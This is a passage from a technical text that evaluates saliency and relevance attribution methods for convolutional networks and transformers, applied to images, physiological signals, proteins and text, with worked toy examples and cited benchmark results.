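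In the photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues take this to show that the stripes are important for predicting that class. But an upsampled Grad-CAM map hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so the stripes must come from guided backpropagation, which also showed them when the class was the dog. The stripes would presumably appear in Guided Grad-CAM for any class whose Grad-CAM map covered the cat, including "Persian cat". Guided backpropagation also does badly on randomisation tests, and for some random networks its map is provably close to a copy of the input, so the fine texture may come more from the photograph than from the network.

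### What the human studies measured

In one test of Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps for PASCAL VOC photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. The test used 90 pairs of image and class, with four kinds of map for each pair and nine ratings for each image. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Random guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM was a real but modest improvement on a method that gave the workers no useful information about the class.

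In the other study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the maps help people recognise the better of two networks. They compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier, using only images that both had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Most of the preference for VGG-16 therefore appeared without Grad-CAM, and the workers may simply have found VGG-16's maps tidier.

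Neither study included plain Grad-CAM maps, so neither can show that the fine detail helped anyone. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test without people, in which Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and each map. The correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, so adding the detail to Grad-CAM raised it by 0.007. Covering patches is a poor way to test detail finer than a patch, so the small gain doesn't prove the detail wrong, but Guided Grad-CAM still lacks good evidence that its detail is faithful.

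### Using the finer grids of earlier layers

A more direct way to get detail is to make the class activation map at an earlier layer. VGG-16 has a grid of 56 by 56 cells after its second pooling layer, compared with 7 by 7 after its last. However, Grad-CAM works badly at earlier layers because it gives each channel a single weight.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, give every cell its own weight, equal to its derivative if that is positive and zero otherwise:

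M(p) = Σ_k ReLU(∂S_c/∂f_k(p)) · f_k(p)

LayerCAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM at the same layer. On the toy network it gives (5, 0, 0, 0), the same as HiResCAM. The two methods differ when a cell contains evidence against the class. If B's nonzero output weights were −1.5, the score would be 4 − 3 = 1. HiResCAM would give the first cell 1, but LayerCAM would give it 4 because it drops the negative term before adding.

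Jiang and colleagues merge LayerCAM maps from several layers into one and report better results than earlier methods at locating and segmenting objects. Those tasks score a map on how well it covers the object, but a classifier may need only part of the object, so good results are weak evidence that the map is faithful to the classifier.

Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) ran a more relevant test in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. They kept the half of the pixels with the highest values in each map, blurred the rest, and measured how far the probability of the class fell, averaged over 2,000 images. On a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, LayerCAM's average drop was 24% on a 14 by 14 grid, 27% on 28 by 28 and 31% on 56 by 56. Grad-CAM's drops on the same grids were 45%, 73% and 84%. So LayerCAM does make the earlier layers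 usable, but on this test its finer maps are somewhat less faithful than its coarser ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient becoming noisier further from the output.

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, avoid the gradient by taking the channel weights from LRP. They propagate relevance down to the chosen layer, add it up over each channel, and use the total as that channel's weight:

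α_k = Σ_p R_k(p), M(p) = Σ_k α_k f_k(p)

To make the map more class-discriminative, the method starts the propagation with the chosen class's score and gives each of the other N − 1 classes the negative of that score, divided by N − 1. It takes one forward and one backward pass.

The toy network has only one class, so the contrastive start doesn't apply. LRP passes 4 units to A and 1 to B, so the map is 4 × (4, 0, 0, 4) + 1 × (2, 0, 0, 2) = (18, 0, 0, 18). The better weights don't help with the unused pair, because each channel still has only one weight.

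Lee and colleagues used a similar test, again keeping half of the pixels. At an early stage of ResNet-50, with a 28 by 28 grid, the average drop in probability was 39% for Relevance-CAM, compared with 57% for Score-CAM and 75% for Grad-CAM. At the last layer, all three were between 21% and 24%. On VGG-16, Relevance-CAM's drop rose from 22% at the last pooling layer to 72% at the third. This was still the best result among the methods tested at that layer, but a map with so large a drop is of little use. The finer maps also did not fit the objects' bounding boxes any better. On ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.30 at the earliest stage and 0.34 at the last.

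These results support choosing Relevance-CAM over Grad-CAM for someone who needs to study an early layer, but not as a way to improve on an ordinary last-layer map.

Lee and colleagues also infer that early layers extract class-specific features. In their examples, the early maps separate a zebra from an elephant, and since LRP supplies only one number per channel, the separation must already exist in the feature maps. However, a channel that responds to any stripes, including those on a shirt, would also separate the two animals. In another of their examples, the maps from later layers highlight only a magpie, while the map from the earliest layer also highlights the bar beside it.

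### Carrying the coarse map down

FG-CAM, Qiu and colleagues' own method, combines the two families more directly. It uses a class activation method at the last convolutional layer and LRP below it:

1. Compute the channel weights with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or a similar method.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, but don't add the channels together. Each cell of each channel now has its own value, w_k f_k(p).
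3. Treat these values as relevance and propagate them down with the z-plus rule, and with the bounded-input rule if the map goes all the way to the pixels.
4. Add the channels at the layer where the propagation stops, and set negative totals to zero.

With Grad-CAM's weights, this costs little more than an LRP map. With Score-CAM's, it needs a forward pass for every channel first.

FG-CAM inherits any errors in the Grad-CAM values, as the toy network shows. Grad-CAM's weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so step 2 gives (2, 0, 0, 2) for A and (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) for B. If the z-plus rule then divides these values among the inputs, the map is (2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0.5). Half of its total lies on the pair that the network ignores, yet the map looks as precise as any relevance map. Guided Grad-CAM avoids this problem because its fine map starts from the score, whereas FG-CAM's starts from the Grad-CAM values.

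It did well on VGG-16, the only network Qiu and colleagues tested. With Grad-CAM's weights, its average drop stayed between 18.7% and 19.7% on all three grids, while LayerCAM's rose from 24% to 31%. Qiu and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which blur the most important pixels first, and insertion tests, which start from a blurred image and restore those pixels first. The table gives the area under the class-probability curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

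| Grid | LayerCAM, deletion | FG-CAM, deletion | LayerCAM, insertion | FG-CAM, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.566 | 0.602 |
| 28 by 28 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.541 | 0.592 |
| 56 by 56 | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.586 |

For both methods, a finer grid improves the deletion result and worsens the insertion result. This is probably because blurring a few sensitive spots is enough to damage a prediction, but restoring only those spots isn't enough to recover it. LayerCAM beats FG-CAM at deletion on the two finer grids. Whether the extra detail counts as faithful therefore depends on which test one trusts.

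At pixel level, FG-CAM's average drop was 16.8%, compared with 25.5% for LRP. Both methods used the same rules below the last convolutional layer, so the improvement must come from how they set the relevance at that layer. The LRP baseline also used z-plus in the dense layers, so a composite with LRP-0 or the epsilon rule there would have been a stronger baseline.

None of this shows that the detail within an object is specific to the class. FG-CAM uses z-plus below the last convolutional layer, and Sixt and colleagues' results suggest that this lets the upper layers brighten or dim areas of the map but not change their fine structure. Qiu and colleagues compare FG-CAM with Grad-CAM at earlier layers, where Grad-CAM was already known to fail. I would most like to see a comparison with an ordinary last-layer Grad-CAM map, upsampled in the usual way.

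A less noisy version subtracts each channel's mean at the last layer and keeps only the top 10% of the singular values. At the pixel level, this raised the share of the map inside the object's bounding box from 50% to 65%. But the deletion score got worse, from 0.087 to 0.113, so a map that shows the object more cleanly doesn't necessarily show what the network used more accurately.

### Adding fine attributions up over segments

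Another approach is to add up pixel attributions, as Gaussian smoothing does, but over segments that follow the edges in the image. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) does this with integrated gradients.

Their reason is that attributions summed over a region are more reliable than those of single pixels. They imagined images of two pixels and a function that equals 1 when both pixels are 127 and takes random values of at most 0.5 elsewhere. Changing either pixel from 127 lowers the function from 1 to at most 0.5, so both matter equally. Integrated gradients could still give one of them zero, because the attribution depends on the function's values all along the path from the baseline. But the two attributions always sum to 1 minus the function's value at the baseline, whatever its values in between.

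XRAI divides the image into segments six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it. It computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone assigns no attribution to black pixels. In one example, the black baseline left out the middle of a black beetle. XRAI then builds a mask by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area. The order in which the segments are added is their ranking.

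Signed sums make this class-discriminative because negative values cancel misplaced positive ones, as they did with blurring. Kapishnikov and colleagues show the effect in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the attributions for "cat" summed to a positive value inside the cat's bounding box and a negative value inside the dog's.

The crisp outlines of an XRAI map come from the segmentation, and the network determines only which segments rank highest. *XRAI* reports better results than Grad-CAM and integrated gradients when the most important regions of a blurred image are sharpened first, but this test supports the ranking of the regions, not their exact edges. XRAI maps also lose fine detail. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain which parts of a phone screen make a button look tappable, and warns that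 regions may leave out important details. It adds that people need practice to read the maps and that their values can't be compared between screens.

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, use a simpler and much faster procedure. They compute a guided backpropagation map, take the largest absolute value over the three colours at each pixel, and average these values within each segment:

E_j = (1/|R_j|) Σ_{i in R_j} |G_i|

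R_j is the set of pixels in segment j. SWAG usually starts with about 300 segments, made from the image's colours, the guided backpropagation map, or both. It takes absolute values, so evidence for and against a class can't cancel as it does in XRAI, where this cancellation helps distinguish the cat from the dog. Guided backpropagation also changes little with the class, so there is little reason to expect SWAG to be class-discriminative.

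Hartley and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary deletion and on deletion with retraining, which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. All scores in the table are areas under a curve, and lower is better. The deletion results are for ImageNet, and the retraining results are for ResNet-50 on sets of bird and dog species.

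| Method | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Retraining, birds | Retraining, dogs | Seconds per image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.231 | 0.435 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.344 | 0.03 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | – | – | 30.57 |
| SWAG, segments from colours | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, segments from both | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.172 | 0.319 | 0.18 |
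| SWAG, segments from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.179 | 0.324 | 0.10 |

Guided backpropagation performs by far the best on deletion but the worst after retraining. The scattered pixels it highlights matter to the existing network, but neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a new network can learn from those instead. SWAG is somewhat less precise but finds more of the evidence.

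The results depend on the segments as well as on the attributions. SWAG's deletion score improved with more segments, but beyond 200 to 300 segments, SWAG became worse at locating objects. Segments made from gradients gave the best deletion score and the worst of SWAG's three retraining scores. LIME hides random sets of segments and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Its deletion score on VGG-16 also improved, from 0.107 to 0.082, when the segments were made from gradients instead of colours.

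In a check relevant to the objection to Guided Grad-CAM, Hartley and colleagues kept the colour-based segments but replaced guided backpropagation with other pixel values. On VGG-16, the deletion score was 0.092 with guided backpropagation, 0.134 with the plain gradient, 0.154 with a standard edge detector and 0.170 with random noise. So guided backpropagation contains information about the network that the image's edges don't. But the check used averages over segments, so it doesn't establish whether a single stripe or whisker in the map means anything.

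### Small animals in aerial photographs

A coarse grid should cause the most trouble for small targets. Zhou and colleagues studied a seal detector that works on drone photographs from Glacier Bay in Alaska, where the animals are small and easily confused with dark ice. They chose HiResCAM and LayerCAM for their higher spatial fidelity, but applied both at the last block of a ResNet-50, where neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. Neither method makes that grid finer. A small seal may cover only one or two cells, so when the maps seem to follow its contours, the upsampling could be responsible.

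On 76 test images, an average of 68% of the clearly highlighted pixels fell inside the seals' bounding boxes with LayerCAM, 59% with HiResCAM and 49% with LIME. The standard deviations between images were large, at 25 to 31 percentage points. LIME's brightest point fell inside 122 of the 132 boxes, nearly as many as LayerCAM's and far more than HiResCAM's. LayerCAM may have done better than HiResCAM because it drops negative terms before adding, so they can't cancel out the positive terms in a cell over a seal.

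The deletion experiment in the same study searched for segments in or near each box whose removal lowered the detector's confidence most. It didn't use the maps to choose them, so it doesn't test the maps' detail, but it does suggest how much detail there was to find. Replacing the segments with noise suppressed 80% of detections, while blurring them suppressed only 21%, so the animal's rough shape was often enough for the detector.

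The coarse maps were still useful for finding mistakes. In one false detection, both maps marked a patch of black ice that the detector had taken for a seal. Zhou and colleagues propose adding more pictures of black ice without seals to the training set.

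## Attributing over a whole signal or sequence in a convolutional network

Both procedures work on signals and sequences just as they did on the toy network, whose input was a single row of numbers. The important difference from images is that people often mainly want to know which input channels the classifier relied on, for example which of the twelve leads in a heart trace or the nineteen electrodes in a brain recording. They rarely ask this about the three colour channels of a photograph.

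### One row for all the channels

A convolutional network normally adds its input channels in the first layer. Suppose a signal has two channels, (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and a filter of width 1 adds them at each time step. The feature map is (4, 0, 0, 0), and if the output layer adds up the cells, the score is 4. The class activation map is also (4, 0, 0, 0), and swapping the two channels would not change it. Gradient times input gives each channel its own row, (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0).

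*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the loss with six-channel recordings of badminton strokes. The class activation maps for a "smash" and a "clear" each marked one stretch of time across all six channels, so they couldn't show which part of the movement distinguished the two strokes.

For text and DNA, the channels are only a way of encoding the input. A network may represent each word by 200 numbers. Readers don't need a separate relevance value for each number, so software adds these values to get one per word. DNA is commonly encoded with four channels, one per base, with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the others. Gradient times input therefore assigns all of a position's relevance to the base present, whereas the plain gradient also shows how the score would respond to another base.

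Gradient times input assigns no relevance to an input of zero, which is a problem for signals that oscillate around zero. A 10-hertz brain wave sampled 200 times a second crosses zero every ten samples, so its relevance map has regular gaps that carry no information about timing. Summing the relevance over at least one full cycle removes these gaps.

### A ten-second heart trace

Consider a hypothetical network that classifies 10-second heart traces recorded at 500 samples a second and halves the length of the signal five times. This reduces the 5,000 samples to 157 cells, rounding up. Neighbouring cells are 32 samples, or 64 milliseconds, apart. With twelve leads, a relevance map has 60,000 values and the class activation map has 157.

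In a resting adult, heartbeats come roughly a second apart, or about 16 cells on the map. Each begins with a small P wave. The sharp spike called the QRS complex starts about 160 milliseconds (2.5 cells) after the P wave starts and lasts about 90 milliseconds, covering one or two cells. The broad T wave peaks some 300 milliseconds (nearly 5 cells) after the spike. Judging by spacing alone, the map could separate one beat from the next and the T wave from the spike. It could barely separate the P wave from the spike, and it couldn't show a notch within the spike.

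The receptive field makes this less favourable. If each halving is a single convolution of width 7 and stride 2, the field is 1 + 6 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 187 samples, or 374 milliseconds. A cell centred on the spike can then depend on anything within 186 milliseconds on either side. That includes most or all of the P wave, so the cell could be bright because of the P wave.

Most networks have more layers than that. Adding a convolution of width 7 and stride 1 after each halving widens the field to 559 samples, or 1.1 seconds, longer than a whole beat. The map still has 157 cells and looks no different. It can point to an unusual beat or a stretch of irregular rhythm, especially if the effective receptive field is much narrower than the theoretical one. But determining whether the network used the P wave or the spike requires a relevance map.

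### Depression detection from brain recordings

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared five explanation methods on a network that detects depression from electroencephalograms (EEG), which record electrical activity at the scalp. They cut recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people into two-second windows of 19 channels by 400 samples. The network was InceptionTime, a widely used convolutional classifier for time series. It classified 91% of people correctly on average across five splits that never put the same person in both the training and test sets.

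They applied Grad-CAM to the output of the last block. Because Grad-CAM locates evidence only in time and can't single out electrodes, they paired it with gradient times input, which gives a value for every electrode and sample. The pairing is sensible, but their explanation of why Grad-CAM is coarse doesn't fit the original network. They say the internal features have reduced temporal resolution, so they interpolated the map back to 400 samples.

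The original design in *InceptionTime* (2019) doesn't appear to shorten the signal. Each of its six modules runs filters of length 10, 20 and 40 alongside a max-pooling window and joins the results as channels, which requires them to have equal length. Its receptive-field formula assumes a stride of 1, and the paper criticises earlier networks for pooling layers that discard information. Boniol and colleagues, who adapted InceptionTime, describe a class activation map as being as long as the input. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) assumes padding that preserves the length in its lighter version of the network. Unless Šarčević and Frid's implementation added a stride or a pooling step, the last block had 400 cells for 400 samples and the interpolation changed nothing.

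The map has a value every 5 milliseconds, but it is still coarse because each value may depend on more than half of the 2-second window. The receptive field along the longest filters is 1 + 6 × 39 = 235 samples, or almost 1.2 seconds. Even a path through the shortest filters in all six modules covers 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 samples, or about a quarter of a second. But InceptionTime ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so before the ReLU, Grad-CAM at this block divides the score correctly among the cells, and only the step from cells to samples is uncertain.

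To compare the methods, Šarčević and Frid took absolute values and averaged them over each window, then over each person's windows and over the five splits, to get one number per electrode. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Integrated gradients and "GradCAM" had a τ of 0.93, which means their rankings disagreed on about 6 of the 171 pairs that 19 electrodes form. Shuffling one channel at a time between windows gave rankings close to both, with τ of 0.89 and 0.87. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's attributions over many reference inputs, had a τ of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, or about 48 to 55 pairs in the opposite order.

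The 0.93 agreement with integrated gradients is weak evidence about Grad-CAM. A class activation map has no separate values for each electrode, so the "GradCAM" ranking presumably came from gradient times input, which is closely related to integrated gradients. All five methods also spread their attribution fairly evenly over the electrodes, with Gini coefficients between 0.19 and 0.23 (0 means every electrode gets the same amount), so the order of the electrodes depends on modest differences.

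Averaging over time removes all information about when the evidence occurred. Over 400 samples, an electrode with a relevance of 10 for 20 samples and zero elsewhere has the same average, 0.5, as an electrode with a relevance of 0.5 throughout. Taking absolute values first also makes evidence for depression count the same as evidence against it. Šarčević and Frid looked at timing first, but the maps were unstable and showed no short-term pattern that held across people and splits. The network may rely on ongoing rhythms rather than single events, in which case averaging loses little. Or the maps may be too noisy to show events. The averages can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

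The averaging is more clearly justified when the question is about channels. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) averages each channel's attributions over time to choose which channels to keep, or averages over the channels to choose which time points to keep.

### Recovering the channels with dCAM

One way to get a class activation map for each channel is to slide every filter along each channel separately. Boniol and colleagues call such a network a cCNN and its map a cCAM. Because the convolutions never mix channels, the filters can't detect a pattern that involves several of them, such as two sensors peaking at the same moment.

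Their own method, dCAM, lets the filters cover all the channels together and works out the role of each from what happens when the channels change places:

1. Arrange the D channels in D rows. Each row contains every channel, shifted by one place from the row before, so that each channel appears once in every place.
2. Train a network whose filters cover one whole row at a time and which ends in global average pooling. Its class activation map has one line per row.
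3. Shuffle the channels at random, make the map again without retraining, and repeat this k times. Boniol and colleagues used k = 100.
4. For each channel d, place q and time t, average the map over all the rows in which channel d was in place q. Call this m(d, q, t).
5. Compute the variance of m(d, q, t) over the places q, and multiply it by the average activation at time t over all channels and places.

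The filter weights are tied to specific positions, so moving an important channel should change the activation, while moving an unimportant one should not. The average activation then restricts the map to the relevant time periods.

An invented example with three channels shows how well this works. Suppose that at some moment a row's activation is 9 when channel A is in first place and 3 otherwise. A's averages over the three places are (9, 3, 3), with a variance of 8. Channel B has no influence, but when B is in first place A can't be, so B's averages are (3, 6, 6), with a variance of 2. The same is true of channel C. The map therefore gives A four times the value it gives B or C.

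For D channels, this ratio is (D − 1)², which is 81 for ten channels and 1 for two. With only two channels, B is in second place whenever A is in first, so the two always have the same variance and dCAM can never tell them apart.

Boniol and colleagues tested the method on artificial series with short patterns inserted at known places. In the easier kind, the class depended on whether two of the channels contained the patterns. In the harder kind, both classes contained patterns and differed only in whether the patterns occurred at the same time. The table shows how well each map found the patterns, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet, and the series come from measurements of starlight.

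| Evidence | Channels | CAM | cCAM | dCAM | Random | Accuracy of dCAM's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within channels | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Within channels | 40 | 0.008 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Across channels | 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Across channels | 20 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Across channels | 40 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.58 |

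cCAM is much better than dCAM when each channel can be judged on its own. It is no better than chance when the evidence lies in a relation between channels, because its network couldn't learn the task (accuracy 0.51 to 0.55). dCAM fails for the same reason at 40 channels, where its network is barely better than guessing. Ordinary CAM scores low partly because the test copied CAM's single row to every channel.

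This method makes the input D times larger, multiplies each filter's computation by D, and needs k forward passes per map, although these can run in parallel. Series with more channels also need more shuffles. Someone who already has a trained network has to train a new one, and the map then explains the new network, not the original. The adaptation didn't reduce accuracy much. On Boniol and colleagues' collection of real datasets, average accuracy was 0.793 for the adapted ResNet and 0.766 for the ordinary one, while the adapted InceptionTime fell slightly, from 0.735 to 0.723.

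If the network misclassifies many of the shuffled versions of a series, the map is probably poor. You can check this without knowing where in the series the evidence is.

In a more practical example, Boniol and colleagues trained a network on 76 sensor channels from a surgical robot to recognise novice surgeons. The maps highlighted the gripper angles and some rotation sensors, particularly while the surgeon was tightening the stitch with the right hand. They did not highlight the speed sensors. A training programme could use this kind of result, which ordinary CAM couldn't have produced.

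But a relevance map also has a value for every channel and time step, and computing it takes only one backward pass through the network already in use. Boniol and colleagues compared dCAM only with other class activation methods, so their claim that it is the only viable solution holds at most within that family. A comparison with integrated gradients or LRP on the same artificial series would be much more useful for choosing a method.

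### Residues in a protein

In *Structure-based protein function prediction using graph convolutional networks*, Gligorijević, Renfrew and colleagues (2021) used Grad-CAM to find which residues (the amino acids in a protein's chain) a prediction depended on. Their network, DeepFRI, predicts a protein's function, such as binding fatty acids. A language model trained on about 10 million protein sequences first turns each residue into a list of features. Three layers of graph convolution then mix the features of residues that are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. Two dense layers make the prediction.

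Graph convolutions keep one cell per residue, so the map needs no upsampling. Gligorijević and colleagues call this residue-level resolution and give examples where the map marked known binding or catalytic sites. The training labels described whole proteins, so these matches are good evidence that the network learned something about how the proteins work.

The claim of residue-level resolution is more doubtful. After three graph layers, each cell can depend on residues up to three contacts away. The language model's features also depend on the surrounding sequence, and Grad-CAM includes the language model in f_pre, the part of the network it doesn't explain. The map can therefore indicate a site, but a difference in score between two neighbouring residues may be due to either of them or to something further along the chain. Separating these contributions would require propagating relevance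 back through both the graph layers and the language model.

Grad-CAM's averaging of the derivatives is not a problem for DeepFRI. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Powers Protein Functional Annotation*, DeepFRI pools its residues by taking their mean, so every position has the same weight. Some later models learn a separate weight for each residue, and HiResCAM would be safer for those, for the same reason as in VGG.

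### Words and phrases

In text, a small region is a phrase and the finest useful detail is usually a word. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested whether people can use maps at these two resolutions. The network had 50 filters for each width of two, three and four words. Max pooling over the whole text kept only each filter's strongest response, so at most 150 phrases could affect the score.

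Their version of Grad-CAM for text sets negative derivatives to zero and multiplies each filter's response by its derivative. It assigns the result to every word in the phrase that produced the response, sums the results for each word, and selects the phrases with the highest totals. It does not average over positions, so it is closer to LayerCAM than to Grad-CAM. LRP with the epsilon rule assigned a relevance to every word, and the researchers presented either the top single words or the phrases with the highest total relevance.

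They gave people three tasks. In the first, people compared the evidence from a good and a poor network and chose the more reasonable network. No method did well on this task. In the second, people saw only the top three pieces of evidence and guessed which class the network had predicted. In the third, they saw the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and guessed the true class. In each task, the network had misclassified half of the texts. Scores run from −1 to 1, with confident answers counting double. The table gives the average scores for the last two tasks, on product reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers, and includes LIME, which tests the effect of removing words.

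| Evidence shown | Predicted class, reviews | Predicted class, abstracts | True class, reviews | True class, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM for text, phrases | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| LIME, words | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

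With LRP, phrases worked better than words in every column. On the abstracts, the words that LRP ranked highest helped people less than phrases chosen at random. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend always showing LRP's words in their context. Doing so doesn't make the explanation less faithful, because the phrase scores are only sums of the word scores.

LRP's low scores on the second task came largely from examples the network misclassified. On the reviews, LRP's phrases scored 0.45 when the network was right and 0.08 when it was wrong, while Grad-CAM for text scored 0.64 and 0.66. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that LRP isn't class-discriminative. That may be too broad, since they tested only the epsilon rule, which is nearly the same as gradient times input on a network like this. Words that people associate with a class also tend to score well on this task, whether or not the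 network relied on them. LIME's single words scored highest, so a phrase isn't always necessary.

In the third task, LRP's phrases scored best on the abstracts. In one case, the network wrongly labelled a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for "physics" included the phrase "derive policy gradients". The phrase was poor support for physics, but it helped a person recognise the right field.

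### Signals with evidence planted in them

Attribution maps are harder to check by eye on EEG than on text, because few people can judge whether two seconds of EEG suit a class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) shows that two gradient-based methods give different maps for the same signal and InceptionTime network, and it cites earlier work in which no method was consistently best. The obvious remedy is to build test signals where the position of the evidence is known.

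The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a short feature that identifies the class to a background signal, records the feature's position, and measures how much of a map falls there. Previously, researchers had to write their own signal generator for each study, which made results hard to compare.

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, compared twelve existing methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, with their own on four artificial and three real datasets, and report an average improvement of 11%. Their method is a new kind of network that cuts the series into overlapping segments, multiplies two descriptions of each segment, adds the products over all the segments, and applies a single linear layer. Since every step after the descriptions is a sum, the score divides exactly among the segments, much as it does among the cells in CAM. The comparison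 supports building networks that are easy to explain, but it's less useful to someone who has to explain an existing network.

Even when the generator works perfectly, the network may need only part of the planted evidence that the mask marks. Boniol and colleagues point out that this keeps even a good map from scoring 1. If two peaks identify a class and the network learned only the first, a faithful map should leave out the second. A network may also learn an accidental regularity in the background. Before using the mask to judge any map, it therefore makes sense to remove the planted feature and check that the network's accuracy collapses.

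### Surveying a long sequence

A relevance map for a whole recording takes only one backward pass, so computing time is rarely the reason to start with a coarser map. The problem is that nobody can read 60,000 numbers. A practical procedure is to find the regions first, then look inside them at the level of the input, and then check the rest:

1. Confirm that the network is accurate, and work out the cell spacing and the receptive field.
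2. Make a class activation map of the whole sequence, without upsampling it. Use HiResCAM if the network weights positions separately. Make a second map with the gradient negated, because the ReLU hides evidence against the class.
3. Mark the strongest runs of cells in both maps. Widen each run by half a receptive field at both ends, since the evidence may lie anywhere in a cell's field.
4. Make a relevance map of the whole sequence and read it inside the marked regions, one channel at a time. For an oscillating signal, add up the values over at least one cycle.
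5. Add up the relevance outside the regions, keeping positive and negative values separate. Then replace everything outside with a neutral signal and see whether the score holds.

In the simpler of the two heart-trace networks, the centres of six neighbouring bright cells span 5 × 32 = 160 samples. Adding the receptive field of 187 gives a region of 347 samples, or 0.7 seconds. That leaves about 4,200 values to inspect over the twelve leads instead of 60,000. In the deeper network, the same six cells would give a region of 719 samples, or 1.4 seconds, so the survey would narrow the search much less.

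The relevance map in step 4 should come from the whole sequence. Running the network on only a cut-out region changes the input, so the network may reach its score in a different way.

Step 5 uses separate sums because positive and negative relevance can cancel in a total. If the region contributes 6 and the rest contributes 3 and −3, the relevance outside the region sums to zero, even though there is half as much positive evidence there as inside. The replacement test is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the propagation rule. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* warns that a series of zeros is an unrealistic input and can lead to unreasonable explanations. A stretch of ordinary background from another recording is often a better neutral signal, and trying several shows how much the result depends on the choice.

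Most of these steps can miss evidence that consists of something being absent. If a network reacts to a missing P wave, the trace is nearly flat there, so gradient times input assigns it almost no relevance. The class activation map may still mark the beat, because a cell can respond to a flat stretch. A bright region with hardly any relevance inside it is therefore a reason to try integrated gradients, using a normal heartbeat aligned with the one being explained as the baseline.

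When there are many recordings, the highlighted regions can themselves be analysed as data. Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, merged the classes in each of three standard datasets into two, trained a network on each merged version, and then grouped the signals using both the signals and their maps. This recovered the original classes better than grouping by the signals alone. They treat a map as only a first step in an analysis. They also expect poor classifiers to produce poor maps, which is why the procedure begins with the network's accuracy.

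## Attributing over a whole text or token sequence in a transformer

A standard transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of numbers per token at every layer. A map over the last layer therefore has as many cells as a map over the first, and neither needs upsampling. The deep map is coarse only because the layers mix information between tokens, as in the stack of dilated convolutions. But a transformer mixes much faster, because a single layer can carry information between tokens at opposite ends of a text.

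### Why a deep position is not a token

The mixing happens in attention. Each position computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The products of queries and keys (the attention logits) go through a softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Here d is the length of a query, and row i of A contains the weights that position i gives to each position. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. A skip connection adds their output to each position's existing vector, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

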